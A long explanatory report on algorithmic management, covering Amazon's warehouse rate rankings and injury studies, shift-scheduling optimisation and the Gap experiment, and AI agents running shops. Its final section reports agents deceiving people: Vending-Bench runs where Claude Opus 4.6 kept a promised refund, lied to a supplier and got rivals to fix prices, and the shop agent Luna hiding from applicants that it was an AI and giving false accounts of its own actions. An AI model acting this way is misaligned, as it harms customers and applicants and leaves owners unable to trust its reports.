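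The disciplinary system compares each worker's performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building that week, and the slowest 5 per cent may receive a warning. It exempts people who have worked fewer than 160 hours in total or fewer than five hours in that job that week. If 100 packers all work 10 per cent faster than they did last month, five of them will still be in the slowest 5 per cent, and a target based on the team's performance will have risen. A worker who speeds up enough to leave the slowest 5 per cent moves someone else into it.

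In 2020, workers received a speed warning based on their ranking only if their rate was also no more than half the expected rate, so a team whose members all worked fast would have received none. The Senate HELP Committee could not establish whether this condition still applied in 2024. Amazon told the Committee that it dismisses very few people under this system.

Supervisors are under pressure too. At several warehouses, a program called Apollo gives them a daily list of audits, in which they ask slow workers to state their rate and takt time. One supervisor showed investigators a screen with the claim that workers who play the optional games on their workstations become 20 per cent more productive over time. Amazon denies that it intends the games to make people work faster.

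### From a low score to a dismissal

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board about a worker's complaint over his dismissal. According to documents obtained by The Verge and quoted in Conservative Daily News' *Robots Track, Fire Thousands Of Amazon Employees Every Year, Report Suggests*, Amazon's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". CBS News reported that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in just over a year, roughly 10 per cent of the workforce there.

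Amazon responded that supervisors can override the system, according to Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers*. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reported that the company also said its outside lawyer had been wrong about automatic dismissals. The power to override protects workers only if supervisors use it, and California's rule on automated dismissals has the same problem.

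The Senate HELP Committee obtained a first written warning issued in December 2023 to a worker in DuPont, Washington, who had 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning. The worker explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager who reviewed the case could have dropped it, but excused only the 14 minutes spent walking there and back. The manager counted the other 34 minutes, spent in the toilet itself, as idle time and treated them as misconduct.

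A written warning can lead to a final warning and then dismissal. In two cases in the same records, more than ten days passed before a manager told the worker the outcome. Some workers now time their own breaks or keep a notebook so they can account for a shift long afterwards.

Workers can also receive warnings for mistakes. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a worker who received a write-up for making four errors in a week while picking more than 15,800 items correctly, an accuracy above 99.97 per cent. Amazon told Reuters that such examples did not accurately reflect its current policies. In June 2021 it had announced that it would average time off task over a longer period before speaking to workers, but it did not say how long that period would be.

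### How workers adapt

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* reports a two-year study of Amazon workers that its first author, Cheon, conducted without the company's involvement. She followed two Reddit forums and a Discord channel that warehouse workers run, and interviewed 16 members from 16 warehouses in 12 states. Most were in their twenties and none was a manager. People who discuss their jobs online may understand the tracking better than their colleagues, or resent it more, so the study can't show how common any practice is.

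Amazon had not told some of the workers at the start how it would measure their work. One learned that the company was counting his packages when managers told him his rate, and others searched online or asked colleagues. In the forums, workers swapped tips for raising their rates. They also used what they called "tricks" to cope with the tracking system. But Cheon and Erickson found that these tricks mostly served management's interest in high rates, and doubted that Amazon would try to stop workers from using them.

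To explain this, Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where the men made a game of beating their quotas. The game relieved their boredom and increased the company's output. Cheon and Erickson call the warehouse equivalent "consent-resistance", which can be active or passive, and distinguish it from resistance without consent.

Other ways of coping are more dangerous. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they skipped safety steps, such as using ladders properly or asking for help with a heavy item, because these slowed them down. Skipping these steps raises a worker's rate, and the scan data does not record that they were skipped.

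### How Amazon's injury rates compare

American employers must record injuries that need more than first aid or that lead to consequences such as time off or a change of duties. The Committee calculated Amazon's injury rate from these records. The table compares it with the government's average for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, which is the comparison Amazon prefers. The latest figures from either side are for 2023.

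| Year | Amazon: injuries per 100 full-time workers | Average for large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon emphasises the fall in its injury rate since 2019, which it puts at 28 per cent, and a 75 per cent fall in injuries that kept a worker off work for at least a day. The Senate HELP Committee objects that 2019 was an unusually bad year, when the rate was 24 per cent higher than in 2017. The committee's figures imply a 2017 rate of about 7.3, so the rate fell by only about 10 per cent between 2017 and 2023.

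The two sides also disagree about the benchmark. Amazon says its warehouses should be compared with the largest ones because they average 1,400 workers each. But Amazon runs 168 of the 255 American warehouses of that size and employs nearly 80 per cent of the people in them, so the comparison group is largely Amazon itself. The average injury rate for all warehouses in 2023 was 4.8. According to the Committee, Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. That gap alone does not show that the pace of work is the cause, since the warehouses may also differ in equipment, goods and how carefully they record injuries.

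Amazon argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries should have risen as its deliveries became faster. But it also says deliveries became faster because it stores goods closer to customers and has removed steps from the journey, not because it pushes people harder. If so, delivery times are weak evidence about whether having to work faster injures people.

### What Amazon's own analysts found

Committee staff learned of Amazon's two main studies from testimony in Washington State, where the company was appealing safety citations. They then asked for specific exhibits, and Amazon supplied eight internal documents. Amazon calls its cooperation voluntary, but the Committee might never have known what to ask for without the regulator's legal case.

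The first study, Project Soteria, began in 2020, after injuries fell 40 per cent below 2019 levels in the early months of the pandemic. Its analysts used data on about 423,000 workers to test 42 possible explanations. They concluded that injuries had fallen partly because Amazon had temporarily paused warnings for low speed and given workers unlimited unpaid time off. At some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first speed warning. For an average full-time worker, each additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent.

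The team asked to keep the pause and to test more generous time off. Senior leaders refused. According to a Soteria report, they wanted proposals that would make the work safer without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries. The team then looked for the highest rate that would keep injuries below a set level, which made preventing injuries a constraint instead of the objective. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 units an hour without more injuries, but only with full staffing, over 600 per cent more unpaid time off and other changes. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

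Soteria's conclusions are uncertain. Amazon changed several policies within weeks of one another during a pandemic, which makes their effects hard to separate. A worker already in pain may also slow down and receive a warning before reporting the injury, so a warning could precede a reported injury without causing it. A separate Amazon analysis in 2022 found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at warehouses with robots, but a weak one or none at several other types of warehouse.

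That year, the Soteria team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brings a worker the next container. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to review the evidence. Core AI found that people averaging 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty". It advised against testing the pauses, and Amazon dropped the idea.

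Core AI could not follow individual workers over time, so those who had slowed down because of an injury would have made slow work look dangerous. It also had no data on the rates workers were expected to reach. Even a perfect comparison of fast and slow workers would not show what happens to a worker when the target rises. The abandoned trial could have provided better evidence, especially if Amazon had chosen the warehouses at random.

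The second study, Project Elderwand, examined back injuries among pickers in about 2021. The team recommended at most 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, against an average of 2,398. It estimated that this would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons) by 19.1 per cent. Picks would also fall by 19.1 per cent, so the estimate apparently assumes that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. The team also estimated that each extra 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, which implies that the limit would cut risk by only about 3 to 4 per cent.

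Elderwand proposed using software to enforce the limit by making fast workers take breaks. Amazon says a pilot showed that this was ineffective. The team had designed the pilot to measure disruption to operations, and it included too few workers to detect an effect on injuries. An Amazon witness also testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The pilot's failure is therefore not evidence against reducing picks to prevent injuries, and Amazon could have lowered the expected rate instead.

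Amazon calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the work. But in October 2020, two months after Soteria recommended the change, Amazon reduced the share of workers facing speed warnings from the slowest 5 per cent to the slowest 3 per cent. It later went back to 5 per cent. Amazon has a better argument in the Washington case. After six weeks of testimony, a judge vacated the citations and ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, which is different from finding that the pace was safe. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal.

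### Which harms Amazon has reason to fix

Some of these harms come from measurement errors. If the software counts time lost to a broken conveyor belt or spent talking with a manager as idle, Amazon may discipline a productive worker and gain nothing. Amazon relaxed its definition of time off task, and it had its own reasons to do so.

Amazon may also have misjudged how some safety measures affect productivity. In 2021, a warehouse in Washington tried moving pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift, and their musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average rate dropped at first from 300 picks an hour to 260, but by the end of the three-month pilot it was higher than at the start. If that result held elsewhere, a manager who looked only at the first few weeks would reject a change that benefited both workers and Amazon. Amazon has said publicly that it introduced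 some job rotation, but the Senate HELP Committee could not connect this to the pilot.

The pace of work itself looks more like a conflict of interest. Amazon's leaders had an estimate that suspending speed warnings reduced injuries, and they refused to continue the suspension because it might reduce output. They may have doubted the estimate, but Core AI did not criticize Soteria until two years later. The law gave them little reason to decide differently. By the Committee's count, federal regulators proposed less than $300,000 in total penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years.

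### The French fine

In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses, €32 million, mainly for monitoring staff too intrusively, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024). The authority objected to three indicators, according to DataGuidance. One recorded interruptions of ten minutes or more, and another recorded shorter ones. The third, the "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error when a worker scanned an item too soon after the last one, within 1.25 seconds according to Trans.INFO's *Amazon France fined €32m for monitoring workers*. Amazon may have needed this indicator because speed targets encourage careless scanning.

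European law allows companies to process personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", unless people's rights outweigh it. The CNIL decided that the three indicators were too intrusive to qualify, because workers had to justify even very short interruptions. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data on every worker for 31 days. CPO Magazine reported that Amazon called the conclusions "factually incorrect", but said it would drop the 1.25-second rule and extend its idle-time threshold to 30 minutes.

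On 23 December 2025, six years after the CNIL's inspections, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million. It held that some of the real-time tracking tools were lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. The case concerned how closely Amazon could monitor its workers and how long it could keep the data, but not whether the pace of work was injuring them.

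### American quota laws

By December 2024, four American states had laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas and the penalties for missing them. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas in June 2024, and Amazon repeated that it has no fixed quotas. Without a fixed quota, a worker ranked against colleagues cannot know at the start of a week what speed will keep them out of the slowest 5 per cent, so a useful disclosure would have to include the ranking formula and recent cut-off speeds as well as the expected rate.

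A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would go further. Senator Markey and three colleagues introduced it in May 2024, and he reintroduced it with bipartisan support that September (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report on Working Conditions*, 2024). According to the Senate HELP Committee, the bill would ban quotas that prevent workers from using the toilet or following safety rules. It would also require federal regulators to write a standard on the physical hazards that cause musculoskeletal disorders, so that inspectors could assess the hazards of the work as well as whether the employer had disclosed its targets.

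## Shift scheduling and the choice of what to optimise

Scheduling software decides when people work and how many paid hours they get, so it affects part-timers' income, childcare, classes and second jobs. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 survey of American residents in which 80 per cent of hourly workers said their weekly hours varied, on average by 38 per cent of their usual hours. Two-fifths knew their schedule a week or less in advance. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* attributes this partly to many employers' use of algorithms that keep altering shifts to match expected customer demand.

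### From a sales forecast to a shift

A retailer's finance department typically forecasts a store's sales for a given week from its sales or customer numbers in the same week of the previous year, adjusted for business trends and the weather. A formula then converts expected sales into hours of labour. The software allocates those hours first to full-time staff and then to part-timers, based on when they have said they can work. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so the software gives many of them a few hours each.

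Most scheduling systems encode the employer's requirements, such as predicted demand, minimum staffing rules and a cost ceiling, according to *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Workers' availability enters only as a constraint. The program won't give a student a shift during a lecture, but the student isn't entitled to a shift at any other time. Staff at the clothing chain Gap could generally keep certain hours free, but often had no control over which hours they worked.

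Several people set these terms, most of whom never meet the staff. At Gap, headquarters produced the forecast and the budget, and a program allocated the hours. Store managers could edit the schedule, but if they exceeded the allocated hours, an email to the whole district highlighted their store in red. The program did not account for differences in skill and made it hard to reuse last week's schedule. Williams and colleagues trace most scheduling algorithms to research on scheduling factory machines, which, unlike workers, don't need advance notice.

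### The price of a late change

Suppose a store can choose between two plans for next week. Plan A costs $1,000 in wages but requires ten late changes to workers' shifts. Plan B costs $1,040 and requires only two. A program can weigh the two considerations by minimising a single score:

score = wage cost + λ × number of late changes

Here λ (lambda) is the price, in dollars, that the program puts on each late change.

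| Price of a late change (λ) | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Program picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | 1,040 | A |
| $3 | 1,030 | 1,046 | A |
| $5 | 1,050 | 1,050 | Either |
| $8 | 1,080 | 1,056 | B |

Plan B costs $40 more and avoids eight late changes, which is $5 per change avoided, so the program picks B once λ exceeds $5. λ determines how much workers' interest in a predictable week counts against the wage bill. Leaving late changes out of the objective has the same effect as setting λ to zero, so whoever accepted that default chose a price of zero, even if nobody at the company discussed it.

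A designer could instead impose a constraint, such as a limit of two late changes a week. The program would then pick B even if it cost $2,000. A constraint protects workers better than a price when money is tight, but it can leave the program with no feasible plan when three people call in sick.

The right price for the store to put on a late change depends on what the change costs it. Suppose each one loses the store $6 in sales because the replacement doesn't know the stock. Plan A then costs the store $1,060 in total and plan B costs $1,052. A program with λ at zero still picks A, which is a measurement failure because the program leaves out a cost to the store. Suppose instead that a late change costs the store only $1 but costs the worker $15 in childcare and lost sleep. The store is then $32 better off with A and its workers are $120 worse off, which is a conflict of interest.

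### The Gap experiment

Researchers from three American universities tested which of these descriptions fits a real retailer. They first tried several scheduling practices in three Gap stores in the San Francisco area. In October 2015, before the main experiment, Gap adopted two of the practices in all its American stores. Managers had to publish schedules two weeks ahead, and they could no longer use on-call shifts, which a store can cancel a few hours before they start.

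The main experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to adopt further changes or serve as controls. The three stores from the trial stayed in the treatment group without randomisation, which made 19 treatment stores and 9 controls.

Managers in the treatment stores tried to standardise shift start and end times and to give each person similar shifts from week to week. They also offered some part-timers an informal guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. In 13 of the 19 stores, Gap paid for extra staff at times when the researchers estimated that more people on the floor would raise sales.

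The experiment did not change Gap's scheduling software. Managers overrode some or all of the software's schedules more often than not, so the experiment tested people correcting an optimiser rather than an optimiser with a better objective. Some managers found that this saved time, and one said that writing the schedule now took an hour and a half instead of three or four hours.

### What the company gained

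Williams and colleagues reported that median sales rose 7 per cent in the treatment stores, an increase they valued at $2.9 million over 35 weeks. The extra staffing cost about $31,200. In a later peer-reviewed analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) compared stores by their assigned group, regardless of how fully each manager carried out the changes. They found that sales rose 3.3 per cent and labour fell 1.8 per cent, which together raised productivity by 5.1 per cent. If revenue scales with the sales estimate, the gain was closer to $1.4 million, still far more than the extra staffing cost.

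Kesavan and colleagues attribute the gain to better-run stores, where staff made more effort and found it easier to work their scheduled hours. Preliminary results in the 2018 report also suggested that the treatment stores kept more of their experienced staff, although overall turnover did not fall. Managers described similar effects, and one said that an assistant with regular shifts knew where the products were and could tell customers whether an item was in stock. The software measured none of these effects, so unstable schedules looked cheaper than they were.

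### What workers gained

Schedules became only slightly more stable. The table's second row compares weeks with and without the changes, and the other rows compare treatment stores with controls. The first and last rows cover the second quarter of 2016.

| Outcome | With the changes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person's shifts fell at the same time of day | 66% | 62% |
| Shifts that began or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 41% | 46% |
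| Staff who said they had a say in which days they worked | 75% | 66% |
| Average hours worked per week | 18.3 | 19.9 |

Workers' sleep quality also improved by an average of 6 to 8 per cent, according to the Aspen Institute. However, only about half of the staff answered each of the study's surveys, so the wellbeing results may not apply to everyone.

The last row of the table is less welcome, because about half of the part-timers wanted more hours and on average they did not get them. Some of the reduction in hours was voluntary, as people used the app to give away shifts they did not want. But the fall in labour that Kesavan and colleagues count towards productivity also means that Gap paid its staff for fewer hours. For the 77 people with the informal guarantee, however, the average week rose from 21 hours to 26, and initial analyses found no sign that their co-workers lost hours as a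 result.

### How far the results reach

The experiment covered 28 stores of one chain, whose managers had agreed to take part before they knew which group their store would be in. Because the treatment stores adopted several changes at once, the researchers cannot say how much each contributed. Some of the extra sales may have come from adding staff at well-chosen times rather than from steadier shifts. The cost estimate also leaves out managers' time and the new software that Gap might need to extend the approach to every store.

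Much of the instability came from outside the scheduling program. Week-to-week changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the variation in payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries, promotions and executives' visits after stores had published their schedules. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare for it. A scheduler with a high λ would assign such changes a large penalty, but it could prevent them only if the people planning promotions and visits also had to take that penalty into account.

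Despite the extra sales, Gap had not committed to stable scheduling when the report came out, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*. Gap also cut the required notice from two weeks to ten days at the end of the study. An employer may therefore be slow to correct a measurement failure even after seeing good evidence of it, especially if the wage savings appear in this week's accounts and the lost sales do not.

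### What a scheduling law can change

In October 2015 San Francisco began enforcing rules on scheduling at chain stores. Employers must give two weeks' notice of shifts and a good-faith estimate of each worker's schedule. They must offer extra hours to existing part-timers before hiring anyone new, and they owe workers "predictability pay" when they change the schedule late.

Predictability pay makes late changes part of the cost the employer is trying to minimise. If the law required $10 for each late change, plan A would cost the store $1,100 and plan B $1,060. Even a program designed only to minimise what the store pays its staff would then pick B, so the law would in effect have set a minimum for λ.

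The Gap results are better evidence on whether employers can comply with such laws than on what the laws achieve. The rules covered only five of the 28 stores, and the control stores had also adopted two weeks' notice, so the experiment could not measure the effect of notice. It did show that notice was feasible. Many managers had feared that business was too unpredictable, but apart from three stores with constant management turnover, managers published 90 per cent of schedules on time. Notice alone still left many late changes (the 46 per cent in the table), although workers initiated some of them.

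The 2022 analysis weakens the objection that stable schedules must cost retailers money. It does not show that a law would raise sales by 3.3 per cent, because a law would also apply to managers who would never have volunteered, and managers would have no research team to help them.

### Bringing workers into the design

CEPS argues that policymakers should focus on what these systems optimise and give workers a say in it. Designers can add workers' goals to the objective alongside cost, as λ does for late changes. Workers could set a range of weekly hours, a minimum rest period or the colleagues they prefer to work with. An employer cannot infer these preferences from payroll data, so someone has to ask workers for them. Workers also know about parts of the job that the data miss, and involving them early makes the trade-offs visible before a programmer settles them.

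Milanez's experiment in three German manufacturing firms suggests that such discussions can produce a design that both sides accept. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a version of the simulated system that they thought would improve job quality while keeping the productivity gains. However, the only evidence on productivity is their own judgement.

Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The German setting matters because works councils there have legal rights over workplace technology and, since 2021, have been able to bring in outside experts on AI. Managers who know that a council can delay a system have a reason to listen, so the same discussion might go differently in a firm where managers can ignore the outcome.

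Social Europe's article on collective bargaining makes this objection in general terms, arguing that inviting workers to comment shortly before a system goes live gives them no meaningful influence. It says unions should be able to negotiate a system's purpose and limits, including when the employer later modifies it. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* supports the complaint about timing. It draws on a survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives at eight call centres, and reports that employers in British call centres often consult representatives only after deciding to adopt an AI tool. The representatives have little say over pay or discipline, although software that analyses the sentiment of calls can affect up to 40 per cent of variable pay.

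Evidence on industrial robots suggests that bargaining power affects who gains from new technology. Reporter.gr's *ifo*, a Greek news report on a German study, says that three years after robots arrived, production workers in plants with works councils earned about 10 per cent more than those in similar plants without them. The councils mainly protected routine workers from losing pay, and other employees' wages grew more slowly as a result. Plants with councils also became more productive relative to the rest, although they may have differed in other ways. The result may not carry over to scheduling software, but workers' interests can conflict there too. For example, a λ that protects long-serving staff from late changes could push those changes onto new recruits.

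Changing when works councils are consulted is easier than changing how much power they have. *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the research foundation of Germany's trade unions, proposes that works councils join a moderated discussion of a system's specification. At that stage, a council could still ask for the system to penalise late shift changes. Once the employer has bought the software, the same request may mean paying the vendor for a new version.

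### Which conflicts a better scheduler can remove

Better design can remove conflicts that exist only because the program lacks information. If two plans both cost $1,000 but one involves ten late changes and the other six, the program will choose the second for any λ above zero, at no extra cost to the store. It can likewise swap two workers who would each prefer the other's shift. Design can also remove conflicts in which the employer has misjudged its own interest, as Gap apparently had, if somebody measures the lost sales and headquarters acts on the result.

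When stability still costs the employer more than it returns, no setting of λ satisfies both sides. A store with a fixed budget of 400 hours a week cannot give 30 people the 20 hours each wants, however good its software. Designers can still make the terms of the conflict explicit. A union can bargain over a price of $3 or $8 far more easily than over a program that "balances" everyone's needs, and an inspector can check the agreed price against the plans the program rejected.

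The penalty for a late shift change is informative only if "late" is defined well. If it means less than 48 hours' notice, a manager can announce changes 49 hours ahead and incur no penalty, so workers need a say in the definition as well as the size of the penalty.

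## AI agents that run shops and manage staff

A language-model agent told to run a shop at a profit has to infer what the owner would want when, say, a worker turns up late for the third time. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has put several in charge of small businesses. It began with vending machines and in 2026 opened a shop and a café with human staff. That summer the shop's agent recommended letting go of a worker who was often late, and Andon Labs dismissed the worker. The company believes this is the first time an AI boss has fired a person, although, according to its own records, people steered the decision.

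### Project Vend

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of it. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. The software developer Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could set prices, search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic explained that the shop's full history would not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. An agent with this limit has to look up older decisions before it can apply them.

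Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, lost money in the first phase of the experiment and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it gave in to customers who wanted discounts.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers. It also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. The business expanded to New York and London and became profitable, according to The Decoder. A Russian summary of Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, says that set procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from Seymour Cash.

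Claudius was still a poor judge of staffing matters. According to Learn Anthropic, when an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also confused choosing a name for the chief executive with electing one, and nearly gave an employee the post before someone intervened. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters testing a similar machine in their newsroom manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

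### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation called Vending-Bench. The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, described the original version in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 and must find suppliers, order stock and set prices for a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, lost track of an order or fell into a loop of irrelevant messages, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

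In a later version, which lasts a simulated year, the agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record average of about $8,000. The model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. It told a supplier that it bought from nobody else while also ordering from others. In a variant with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to coordinate prices.

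If the owner cares only about the balance, the unpaid refund reflects a conflict of interest, because the owner gains what the customer loses. But a real owner might also lose customers or face a lawsuit, and if the simulation doesn't deduct those costs, the balance is a poor measure of the owner's interests. Vending-Bench is therefore useful evidence of what a model will do under a blunt instruction, but weaker evidence of how it would treat people in a real shop, especially if the model can tell that its customers are simulated.

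### Luna's budget and powers

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, opened on 1 April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to run the shop at a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It messages them on Slack and receives still images from security cameras. Customers pick up a corded telephone and tell Luna what they want to buy.

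*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post published in Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened, claims that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and referred problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board", apparently people at Andon Labs. The post says that Luna could fire staff ("technically yes") but would first work with anyone whose performance became an issue. A model's description of its own future conduct is weak evidence, and the records of the following months are more informative.

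Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. It also handles personnel matters, such as paying someone whose shift Luna has cancelled, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote at the launch, adding "For now", Fortune (2026) reports. Andon Labs says it overrules Luna only if a decision is illegal or unethical, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

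The guarantee covers employees but not the contractors Luna hires. One painter finished a job at the shop but complained about having to take part in AI experiments that "ultimately serve only themselves", according to Claw Times, which reposts reporting by NBC News and Business Insider.

### Hiring and disclosure

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

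Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It reasoned that saying so in the job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that he couldn't see the interviewer's face because her camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Other candidates did not realise they were talking to an AI, according to The News International's *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco*.

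Luna's explanation describes a conflict of interest between the owner and the applicants. If the information would deter good applicants, they would consider it relevant to whether they wanted the job. Withholding it gave the owner a larger pool of candidates, to the candidates' disadvantage.

Reports also differ on how Luna paid its staff. SUCCESS says that Luna set female employees' pay $2 an hour below a male hire's, and the local news site SFist made a similar claim in a headline in April. LobsterBlog, which comments on Andon Labs' findings from its first four months, says that the company's agents paid above market rates. Both claims could be true. With only two or three employees, a $2 gap might reflect the workers' sex, their experience or what each of them asked for. Giving the agent the same applications many times with only the names changed could test whether sex affects the pay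 it sets. If the agent does discriminate, Andon Labs would be responsible as the employer.

### Monitoring, errors and false statements

Luna tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones in response to a camera image of an employee using their phone during a slow hour. Petersson said that this felt "dystopian". The employee may have done the shop no harm, since there was little to do, but the image could not show whether any work was waiting.

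Luna also made false statements. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says that Luna lied about actions it had taken at the shop. The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not represent the OECD's official view. Moneywise likewise says that Luna "routinely overpromised" and even lied. A false report that a task is finished could be an attempt to deceive or an error about what the agent has done. Either is a problem for an owner who relies on the agent's reports, and the remedy is to check them against bank records, emails and camera images.

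Many of Luna's mistakes were easier to spot. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for a job in San Francisco, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu. It also failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop closed for three days in its first month for lack of staff.

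In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something in the shop while Luna was offline. The employee there was not authorised to take their money. Torous and Noorily then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, dealing with broken payment links and contradictory instructions, before their mugs arrived in pieces. A human shop manager who expected to be away would normally let an assistant take payments.

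### A lenient and unprofitable manager

Luna was more indulgent with staff than the phone rule might suggest. According to LobsterBlog, Luna and Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved every request for time off, including seven made less than 48 hours ahead that left the business closed. They forgave all 27 late arrivals in the period without a warning. Luna also offered to lend an employee money and nearly broke labour laws, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

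Staff had mixed views of working for Luna. One part-timer told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity", but he worried about its failure to make money. Easy rules and generous leave benefit workers less if the shop may soon close. His colleague Felix Carson told TIME that he disliked working for an AI and was there because he needed a job, according to Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account of the magazine's report.

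The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. After five months its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which also draws on TIME. The Hustle reports that the shop was "down $62k" after four months, perhaps because it mistook the money remaining for the money lost. The five-month fall of $38,814 is only slightly more than five months' rent, $37,500, so it is little evidence of how well Luna traded unless we know whether rent and wages came out of that account. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even.

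Mona, the agent running a café in Stockholm, had similar strengths and weaknesses. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applications, held phone interviews and made an offer. It mostly managed to deal with European regulations, according to The Hustle. But Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of its first week, when it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. They could correct Mona without much risk because its mistakes involved things only they could see.

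### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs published an account of the dismissal with extracts from Luna's messages. TIME published its own report the same day, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and had opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when they were working alone. The dismissal apparently took place in July.

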